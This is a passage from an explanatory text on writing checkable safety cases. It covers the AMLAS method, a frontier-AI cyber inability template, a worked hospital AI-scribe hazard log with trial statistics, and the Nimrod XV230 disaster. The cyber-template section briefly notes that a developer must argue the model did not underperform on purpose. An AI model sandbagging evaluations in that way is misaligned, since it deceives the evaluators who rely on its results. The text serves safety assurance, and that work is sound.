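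The analyst was asking whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this question for all evidence, and give a formula for it by Kemeny and Oppenheim. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, the weight of the evidence is

> [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Strong evidence scores well above zero, useless evidence about zero, and counterevidence below zero.

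Invented figures for the hospital show the difference it can make. Suppose the claim is that doctors really compare the doses. The chance that every summary in March carries a signature might be 0.98 if they do and 0.97 if they sign without reading, which gives the signatures a weight of about 0.005. The chance of correcting at least 190 of 200 planted errors might be 0.6 for doctors who compare the doses and 0.001 for doctors who don't, which gives the trial a weight of 0.997. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers here, and attempts to calculate confidence in a whole argument are even more controversial. But the informal question is enough to show that the signatures are nearly worthless as evidence of careful checking.

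An author can also use defeaters to look thorough, by raising weak objections and answering them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends a written rationale for each defeater, especially when the author dismisses it, so that reviewers can audit the reasoning. A list of defeaters can also be incomplete, just as a list of hazards can. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team argue that the system is unsafe. This seems better than asking the author to think harder, because that team needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

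### From hazard to test in AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, apply this kind of argument to components that learn from data. AMLAS is a method from the University of York with six stages, each with a GSN argument template. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. The guidance follows one example through several stages, which begins with the danger that a self-driving car fails to notice someone at a crossing:

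1. The engineers give the car's object detector a requirement that does not mention machine learning. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. They translate this into requirements that someone can measure on the learned model. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The model must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and across the expected range of lighting.
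3. They derive requirements for the data. The pictures must come from cameras positioned as they will be on the car, and must cover all times of day and several kinds of light. Whoever labels a picture must mark the point of the pedestrian closest to the road.
4. They test the model on verification data that the developers have never seen, collected by people who are trying to make it fail.

Whoever writes the safety case must also justify each step in writing. For example, they justify the translation into measurable requirements and report why this kind of data is good enough to train a safe model. A checker can then identify which step is unsound. The guidance mentions a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients. An overall accuracy figure could easily hide that problem, but a stated requirement for the balance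 of the sexes would have exposed it before training.

The link between the first two steps is probably the hardest to justify. The guidance offers 0.93 as an example and does not derive it from the requirement about pedestrians. Whether that accuracy is safe depends on how the errors are distributed. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36 in that time. A model that misses a random 7% of people in each picture will almost never miss the same person 36 times, but one that misses the 7% who wear dark coats may miss the same person in every picture. Both models have an accuracy of 0.93, so the warrant has to rule out the second. AMLAS requires developers to validate their translation of the requirement, usually through expert review or simulation, but it cannot provide the justification for them.

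AMLAS also takes the safety requirements for the whole car as given, and mainly covers models that are trained on labelled examples before they are used. The hospital could not apply the second step as directly to its language model, because a good discharge summary cannot be defined as exactly as the smallest box around an object.

### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) attempt a similar chain, using CAE to argue that a model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. In 2024, developers relied largely on such arguments, whether or not they wrote them out.

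The template's top claim is that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably, and that including one would make the claim look more rigorous than it is. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that a definite claim is true, namely that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.

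The argument for testing only the "easiest" risk models is that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is doubtful, because a model might teach beginners poorly and still solve the one step on which an expert was stuck.

No one can ethically test the claim on a real power station, so the template relies on proxy tasks, which evaluators can run and which should predict the dangerous ability. It proposes two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. This branch of the argument ends in a claim that a test score can refute, for instance that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

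The developer must then give evidence for each step back up the argument. Goemans and colleagues suggest using expert opinion and experiments with people at each skill level to show that the exercises and the pass mark are suitable. They ask for records of the prompts, tools and extra training that the evaluators tried, and for independent review of the transcripts, to show that the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. The developer also has to argue that the model did not underperform on purpose. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues name is that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on.

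### The objection to claim C2.2

The branch for novel attacks is much shorter. Feakins and colleagues object that its main claim, C2.2 ("This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack"), rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The template lists three pieces of evidence for the claim: that the developer monitors the model and the wider threat landscape, that a protocol exists for revising the safety case if a new risk appears, and that another exists for taking the model offline in an emergency.

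The objection is correct but minor as a point about notation. Goemans and colleagues name the argument steps that divide their other high-level claims, but name none between C2.2 and its evidence. Their reason, given in the accompanying text, is that a developer cannot test for attacks nobody has thought of and so has to watch for them. They also attach evidence directly to claims elsewhere in the template, as do Feakins and colleagues in their GSN case study, where the lower goals rest directly on solutions.

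The objection is much stronger if it is about the missing warrant. C2.2 is a claim about what the model can do, but all three pieces of evidence are about what the developer will do. A developer could have the same monitoring and protocols for a harmless model as for one that regularly invents new attacks, so the evidence has a weight of about zero by Bloomfield and Rushby's test.

The same evidence could support a different claim, that the developer will notice a novel attack and withdraw the model before the attack does unacceptable harm. The developer would have to show that monitoring can recognise an unfamiliar attack in time, that the model can be withdrawn, and that the company would withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues name defeaters for most of this. Harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, monitoring may not catch the misuse of open-source models in time, and companies have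 strong incentives not to shut down a product. They leave these defeaters for a full safety case to answer. The objection therefore holds. Answering it would require changing the claim rather than adding a box to the diagram, and this branch would then no longer be an inability argument.

### Valid arguments with false premises

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An author can easily achieve this by adding a premise. The hospital could add "if doctors correct 190 of 200 planted errors in a trial, they correct at least nine in ten real errors on the ward", which would make its argument from the trial valid. Any doubt about the trial would then become doubt about that premise. This is still an improvement, because a reader can see the premise and challenge it, but the hospital learns nothing new about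 its doctors by adding it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, expects a better process for writing safety cases to help more than new notations or tools, and wants authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe.

One step in the cyber template is well-formed but has a false premise. A side claim states that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that could make the risk unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues ask for no evidence because they consider the two kinds opposites, which would make the claim logically true. But their appendix defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. An attack that researchers have published but no criminal has tried fits neither definition. They could fix this by defining a novel attack as any attack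 that is not conventional. The published attack would then fall under C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, and the developer would wait to see whether anyone used the model for it, even though the developer could have tested the model on it before release.

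## What must be written down before a claim can be found false?

A hospital can write down every warrant in its argument and still leave a claim too vague to be found false. Suppose it claims in its safety case that doctors correct nearly all wrong doses before a note enters the patient's record, and an auditor finds 40 wrong doses in last month's records. The hospital could reply that the supplier has changed the model since the trial, that the notes came from the night shift, that some of the doses were only slightly off, or that 40 is very few among so many notes. Any of these replies might be fair, but the auditor cannot tell because the hospital never wrote down which model and shifts the claim covers, what counts as a wrong dose, or how many wrong doses would be too many.

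An entry in the hazard log is specific enough when the hospital has settled such questions before anyone finds an error.

### The items in a checkable entry

The following example uses invented numbers. A hospital group has an AI tool that drafts 1,000,000 clinical notes a year, and 1 in 500 contains a wrong drug dose, which makes 2,000 errors. If doctors catch 90% of them, 200 reach patients' records. The group will tolerate only 50, so its doctors may miss at most 50 of the 2,000 errors, or 2.5%. A complete entry for this hazard has eleven items, and each one takes away an excuse:

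| Item | The group's entry | Excuse it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2 of the tool, with the model and prompt in use on 1 March | "That was a different model." |
| Operating conditions | Notes in English on adult inpatients, on all shifts at all six hospitals | "We never meant it for night shifts." |
| Cause and harm | The model copies a dose from an old prescription, and a later doctor prescribes from the note | "We had another kind of error in mind." |
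| Mitigation and mechanism | The doctor who signs the note compares every dose with the drug chart, which the model cannot edit, and so sees any difference | "A doctor did look at it." |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist, who can suspend the tool | "We thought the IT department was watching that." |
| Measure | The share of wrong doses still in the note after signing, where "wrong" means different from the chart. The group also counts correct doses that doctors change | "We don't call that an error." |
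| Threshold | At most 2.5% missed, fixed on 10 March, before the trial | "Five per cent is still very good." |
| Test conditions | 119 errors, copied from an audit of unedited drafts and planted in ordinary shifts without warning | "Real work is different." |
| Result and uncertainty | Doctors corrected all 119. With 95% confidence, they miss at most 2.5% | "It was only a rough figure." |
| Residual risk and who accepts it | Up to 50 wrong doses a year, accepted by the medical director | "Nobody agreed to that." |
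| What would void the claim | A new model, prompt or chart system, or three wrong doses in an audit of 10,000 signed notes | "That was bad luck." |

A hundred entries of this length would be tedious to write and read. Many hazards share a version, operating conditions and an owner, so the safety case can state these once and refer back to them. Each hazard usually needs its own mechanism, measure and threshold.

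Some hospitals may be unable to fill in the version. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft a note from a conversation between doctor and patient. They could not get a version identifier for any of the three, so they could only date the notes. A hospital in this position can enter the date of its trial instead, but if the supplier replaces the model a week later, nobody at the hospital will know that the evidence is out of date. The hospital should probably make notice of updates a condition of buying the tool.

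A reader who knows the mechanism can see where the mitigation is likely to fail. In the example, the check works because the drug chart is independent of the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and language models share, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If the chart contains an ambiguous abbreviation, the model and then the doctor may misread it in the same way. A tester who knows the mechanism would plant some errors of this kind.

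The measure needs a definition of an error, which can matter more than anything about the tool. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers judge possible errors in the scribes' notes, then took 1,295 of these and changed only the instructions to the reviewers. The reviewers counted 9.3% as errors under a strict instruction to reject an error whenever they defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient one. A wrong dose is easier to define than a bad note, but the group still has to decide whether "1 g daily" is wrong when the chart has "500 mg twice daily".

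The measure also has to cover false alarms, because a doctor who rewrote every dose would correct all the planted errors but make many correct doses wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) says that a detection rate can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate. One automated checker in the paper's tests flagged 98.7% of the error-free notes.

The group should fix the threshold before the trial, because someone who wants to keep the tool will find almost any result acceptable afterwards. The trial cannot show that 50 is the right limit, so someone has to defend that number, perhaps by counting the wrong doses in notes that doctors write unaided. With a single limit, a slightly high dose of paracetamol also counts the same as a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening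 Generative AI*, doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The group could use such a scale to set a much lower limit for the worst errors.

### Why 119 planted errors

Let *p* be the probability that a doctor misses a wrong dose. If *p* is the same for every error, and missing one error doesn't make missing another more likely, the probability that doctors correct all *n* planted errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The group wants a trial that doctors with a miss rate of 2.5% or more would pass at most one time in twenty. It therefore needs

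> (1 − 0.025)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 = 118.3, so the group has to plant 119 errors and doctors have to correct every one. "With 95% confidence" means that this procedure would wrongly pass doctors at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For *p* = 2.5%, it gives 120. Conversely, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula for software that flags likely errors in medical summaries. It tolerates a 15% risk of missed omissions, which requires at least 19 documents; the rule of three would give 20.

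Planting errors saves a lot of work. To show directly that the rate of wrong doses is no higher than 50 in 1,000,000 notes, or 1 in 20,000, someone would have to compare about 60,000 signed notes with their charts and find no wrong dose. For much rarer harms, a test may be impractical even with planted errors.

Good doctors can easily fail a zero-failure test. If they miss only 1% of wrong doses, they will correct all 119 only about 30% of the time. The group could instead plant 188 errors and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence, but it has to choose this design before seeing any results. It also has to report every attempt. Doctors who miss exactly 2.5% have about a 5% chance of passing a single trial, but if the group runs ten trials and reports the best one, their chance rises to about 40%.

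The trial described earlier, in which doctors corrected 190 of 200 planted errors, would fail by a wide margin. The doctors missed 5% of the errors, and allowing for chance, their true miss rate could be as high as about 8%.

### How often doctors miss errors

There is little evidence on how well doctors check AI drafts. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, notes that studies of scribes in use measure the time doctors save and the burden on them, but not whether they catch errors. Other studies that do measure error-catching suggest that the example's 90% is optimistic, and 97.5% more so.

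PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. At that miss rate, about 1,330 of the example's 2,000 wrong doses would reach the record.

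The closest match to the hospital's tool comes from a trial of discharge documents in a paediatric emergency department, where the errors were the model's own rather than planted. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, which is a sign of real review. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

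Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 58 final records. But by the rule of three, 58 records are too few to rule out a serious error rate of about 5%, which would be 50,000 notes a year in the example.

Bedi and colleagues report similar performance for omissions. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries when unaided and 60.3% when software highlighted likely problems.

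None of these studies measured how often doctors catch wrong doses when they check line by line against a chart. That is probably an easier task, because the doctor knows where to look, so the group's doctors might do much better. But the group would be claiming a catch rate of at least 97.5% when the figures from these studies run from 27% to 82%, so it would need its own trial to make that believable.

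The group could also try to reduce the number of errors that doctors have to catch. If doctors catch 90% of them, the group can meet its limit with a model that gets the dose wrong in 1 note in 2,000, but if they catch only a third, the error rate can be no higher than about 1 in 13,000. Using ordinary software to compare each dose with the chart and block any mismatch may be easier than training doctors to miss almost nothing.

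### How a perfect result can mislead

The claim could still be false even if the doctors correct all 119 planted errors. In most of the following cases, planting more errors of the same kind would not show that it is false.

**The planted errors are too easy to catch.** Suppose the researchers plant only tenfold overdoses, and doctors catch every one but miss 30% of the wrong doses that the model copies from old prescriptions. If a fifth of the model's 2,000 real errors come from old prescriptions, 120 wrong doses will reach the record. Differences this large seem realistic, since clinicians in the paediatric trial caught unsupported additions three times as often as wrong expansions.

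Some real errors are much easier to spot than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which a doctor would catch at once. A busy doctor could easily sign off on other errors. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that some tools confused drugs with similar names, and that one recorded demyelination, a type of nerve damage, when the scan result was "null demyelination", meaning there was none.

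Copying the model's past mistakes is better than inventing errors, but only if the researchers include mistakes that doctors missed. Doctors' corrections contain only the mistakes they caught, so the example takes its errors from an audit that compares unedited drafts with the charts.

Automated checkers have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues set the pass marks of several checkers using notes from which they had removed a single fact, then tried the checkers on real notes from commercial scribes. One checker flagged 6.2% of the clean test notes, but 44.2% of the real notes in which earlier reviewers had found nothing wrong. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the real notes lacked more facts than the test notes did, but the test notes were still a poor guide to how the checker would behave in use.

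**The doctors know about the trial.** Doctors who normally miss 10% of wrong doses might miss 1% while a researcher is watching. The group would then report that it had met its limit while 200 errors a year went through. Keeping the trial secret is not enough if the planted errors are too frequent. With 119 errors in 200 notes, doctors would notice within hours that something was wrong with the tool. To plant errors at the model's own rate of 1 in 500, the researchers would have to spread them over 59,500 notes, about three weeks' work for a group that produces 1,000,000 notes a year. The researchers need to look up only the notes with planted errors. They must also hold those notes back until someone has removed any error the doctor missed, since the trial could otherwise harm a patient.

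**A few doctors account for most of the misses.** The calculation works only if each planted error is missed or caught independently of the others. Suppose 5% of doctors sign without reading and the rest catch everything. The group's true miss rate is then 5%, twice the limit. If the researchers give seven doctors 17 errors each, for the same total of 119, there is a 70% chance that none of the seven is careless and the trial records no misses. The researchers should spread the errors over as many doctors as they can, and the entry should state how many took part.

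**The supplier updates the model.** A new version may make more errors, or errors of a different kind. Even a version that makes fewer errors can void the claim. If it gets the dose wrong in only 1 note in 1,000, but doctors miss 10% of those errors because they are subtle, 100 wrong doses a year will reach the record.

According to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), Abridge, which makes AI scribes, tests its updates by comparing new versions with old ones and then monitoring clinicians' edits, ratings and comments. Edits help find problems that clinicians notice but, as Yesil points out, not the errors they miss. A fall in edits may even be a bad sign. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which residents edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of doctor-written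 ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

This is why the last item in the example includes an audit of signed notes. At the tolerated rate, an audit of 10,000 notes would find three or more wrong doses only about one time in 70, so that result would be good reason to withdraw the claim. The audit is a weak test, however, because even if 200 wrong doses a year were getting through, a single audit would find three or more only about a third of the time. The pharmacist would have to repeat it regularly, and should also repeat the trial after any update.

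### Is a false number worse than a vague sentence?

Some people would rather have no number than a bad one, because a figure such as 2.5% looks like a measurement and readers tend to remember it after they have forgotten its conditions. "Clinicians review the output" at least doesn't lead readers to overestimate how much the hospital knows. Goemans and colleagues left a numerical risk threshold out of their cyber template partly for this reason.

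The example has this fault. The group multiplied the miss rate by 2,000 errors to get "up to 50 wrong doses a year", but its 95% confidence covers only the miss rate. If the group got the figure of 1 in 500 by finding 20 wrong doses in 10,000 drafts, the true number of errors could plausibly be from about 1,200 to 3,100 a year. With 3,100 errors, a miss rate of 2.5% would put nearly 80 wrong doses in the record. The group should either state this wider range or plan for 3,100 errors, which would mean a miss-rate limit of 1.6% and about 185 planted errors.

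A reader who sees only the headline figure from the scribe census could be misled even more. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, with a 95% interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. That interval covers only sampling error. When they varied the standard for counting a failure, the share of notes with one ranged from 28% to 97%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI, so they have an interest in showing that notes need checking, but they published the reviewers' instructions and the wider range along with the headline figure.

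The objection is right about numbers that look more certain than they are, but vagueness is a poor remedy. A hospital with no trial of its own could write: "We have not measured how many wrong doses our doctors miss. In studies of similar tasks, doctors missed between a fifth and three quarters of errors." That estimate is very uncertain, but a reader can check both sentences, and the medical director learns what kind of risk she is accepting. A wide range can also be found false. If the hospital estimates that its doctors miss between 1% and 20% of wrong doses, a trial in which they miss 40% will show that the estimate was wrong.

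The objection is much stronger when no measurement supports a number. A committee that has no past cases to count and no way to run a trial can still agree on a probability of 0.003, and the third decimal place will only mislead people. The committee would do better to write down who made the judgement, what they considered and what would change their minds.

### Claims without numbers

Many useful claims in a safety case contain no measurement. Such a claim is checkable if people who disagree about whether it is true would agree on what observation would settle it. For example, an engineer can check the claim "The model has no connection to the pharmacy's ordering system" by inspecting the connections and trying to place an order. The hospital can check the claim "The chief pharmacist can suspend the tool at night without anyone else's approval" by running a drill at three in the morning.

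A supplier might claim that its scribe never records a physical examination in the note of a telephone consultation, since a doctor cannot physically examine a patient by telephone. One note that records an examination would refute this claim. In the scribe census, Fox and colleagues found such notes from two of the three scribes they tested. In one consultation, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, and the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

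Words such as "important", "adequate" and "clear" are harder to check, because two honest reviewers can read the same note and disagree. In their study of automated checkers, Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how much various details in a consultation mattered, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.177 without written criteria and 0.662 with a written rubric for each grade. The two results aren't entirely comparable, because the second test used a different pair of models and different details. But a clinician from outside the study also applied the rubric to 12 errors from the scribe census, and gave 9 of them the same grade and the other 3 a grade one step away.

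Agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, because the rubric could be wrong about what matters to patients. But the rubric lets a second person repeat the assessment, and if they get a different answer, both sides can discuss the reason. Often the author can go further and replace the word of judgement with a task. For example, "The discharge summary is clear" gives a reviewer little to check, but it could be rewritten as "A doctor who has never met the patient can tell from the summary alone which drugs to start, stop and continue." That claim still has no number in it, but the hospital can test it by giving some summaries to doctors from another ward.

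## Why do safety cases turn into boilerplate?

A checkable claim takes longer to write than a vague one, and it lets other people show that the author was wrong. An author who can get a safety case approved without such claims has little reason to include them. Much of the text in such a safety case is boilerplate, which someone could copy into another system's safety case without making it false. For example, "Clinicians review the output" would fit almost any medical AI tool.

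The best-known example of a worthless safety case comes from military aviation. Its authors had listed the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire during a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the later inquiry, described the accident in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil industry. The crew had warnings of fire and smoke within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

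After a two-year investigation, Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay (executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Engineers had created this danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a second hot-air system in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The danger had therefore existed for more than ten years when work on the safety case began in 2001.

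BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of that work. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in its analysis "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct. Many of the open hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The project team had not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off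 the work although its representatives had not read them at all. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave's speech to nuclear engineers, adds that QinetiQ signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later said it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. FlightGlobal reported that the air force's own board of inquiry also called the rating "overly optimistic".

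Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record is evidence of safety, but weaker than it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one fire in 100,000 hours. If only 30,000 of those hours were on flights with refuelling, the rate on those flights could be as high as one in 10,000. There had also been warnings, including fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, a few months before the safety case was finished.

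Counting the entries marked "Open" would have shown that the work was incomplete. This is the easiest kind of check, and it would have been enough to stop the handover. But once the project team had marked H73 "Tolerable", the entry would have passed the same check, even though nobody had moved the duct.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. His conclusion is convincing because hazard H73 was already on the safety case's list, although he knew where the fire had started and the people writing the case had many other hazards to consider. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for the company's failings in applying its own procedures and apologised for them.

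### Would shorter safety cases help?

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. He wrote that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, in which thick reports reassured people about dangerous equipment. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Each type of aircraft would have one case and one register of its risks. The armed services and their regulator would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write the Nimrod safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

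He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). This definition would probably have been a step backwards, because it leaves out the argument, the evidence and the setting, and because the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had been looking for confirmation.

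Home-grown safety cases, written by people who work with the system, should contain less boilerplate, because a mechanic who has wiped up leaking fuel can describe that specific hazard. Making cases shorter is less likely to help. It makes the main hazards easier to find, but a sentence like "Clinicians review the output" is already short and is still boilerplate.

Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. There he suggested, as a compromise, that a safety case could leave out the detailed assessment of each risk if it explained which methods the operator had used and where to find the assessments. This works as long as someone follows the references. Haddon-Cave cites a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, about diagrams that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log,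 where the record is less clear-cut. A reader who followed such a reference for the Nimrod in 2004 would have found "Open", meaning that the hazard was unresolved.

### Late writing, payment and copying

Even an honest author can end up writing boilerplate if they start after the design is fixed, because they can do little with an unwelcome discovery except explain it away. Kelly calls the result the "apologetic safety case", in which something doesn't quite work as intended but is OK for some reason. For example, an engineer who notices on a drawing that a hot duct runs past a fuel pipe can move the duct, but someone who notices it thirty years later has to ask for an expensive modification or explain why the risk is acceptable, which is easier to defend if the explanation is vague.

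Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the general complaint that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development. Habli makes much the same complaint about frontier AI in a paper with Feakins and colleagues, but the two positions are compatible because they concern different industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

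AI developers have a partial excuse for writing safety cases late. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of a model's capabilities become known only after training, so some of the argument has to wait. They could still write down before training which discoveries would prevent a release.

Payment is another cause. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants wrote long reports to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". Some had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Such an author can write only boilerplate that is true of aircraft in general. The customer can easily confirm that a report has arrived, but needs time and expertise to check whether it is right.

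Audits often have the same weakness. A former railway inspector told Cullen's rail inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Paying consultants for each hazard they closed would be even worse, because they could close one just by writing "Tolerable". A customer might do better to hold back part of the fee until an outside engineer has picked twenty entries at random and confirmed them on the aircraft.

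Copying is harder to prevent, because every step can be reasonable. Suppose one hospital writes, "The doctor who treated the patient checks every dose against the ward's drug chart." A second hospital copies the sentence but keeps its prescriptions in several systems, so it changes "the ward's drug chart" to "the patient's records". At a third, pharmacists and nurses do some of the checking, so "the doctor who treated the patient" becomes "a clinician". A clinic that uses the tool for referral letters has few doses to check, so it removes the mention of doses. Each edit made the sentence true of the new place, but the sentence is now more or less "Clinicians review the output".

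Deleting a detail is the quickest way to make a copied sentence true. Careless copying is less harmful in this respect, because it leaves false statements that an auditor can catch. If the second hospital had forgotten to edit the sentence, an auditor who asked to see the drug chart would have found that it was false.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Hawkins lists the problems Leveson identifies, starting with confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to find some.

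This bias also makes claims vaguer. In Bloomfield and Rushby's nuclear example, the analyst arrived at a precise claim about failure-free tests by asking how an unreliable system could have passed them. An author who never asks such questions misses the exceptions and conditions that belong in the claim. Decades of safe flight supported the Nimrod safety case's conclusion, but anyone trying to show that the aircraft was dangerous would have started with the fuel leaks.

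The notation can make the bias worse. Haddon-Cave warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the author starts with the top goal of showing that the system is safe, then fills in the boxes underneath. He had seen diagrams several yards long, and thought people found their complexity comforting.

The bias may also spread to the regulator. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why the same thing didn't happen to "DERs", engineers who approve aircraft designs for the American regulator but often work for the manufacturers. Perhaps it does, or perhaps these engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules, which leave less room for sympathy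 than judging whether a whole system is safe enough.

Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown a safety case free of this bias to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Few documents of any kind would meet that standard. It matters more whether the bias changes the conclusion and whether other methods are less prone to it. Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism of safety cases but add that similar questions arise about all safety activities. A team doing a HAZOP, for example, may also be eager to finish.

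Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection to safety cases for frontier models. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if developers collect unfavourable evidence too. The opposing team suggested by Bloomfield and Rushby would make that more likely.

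### Work that could not have found a problem

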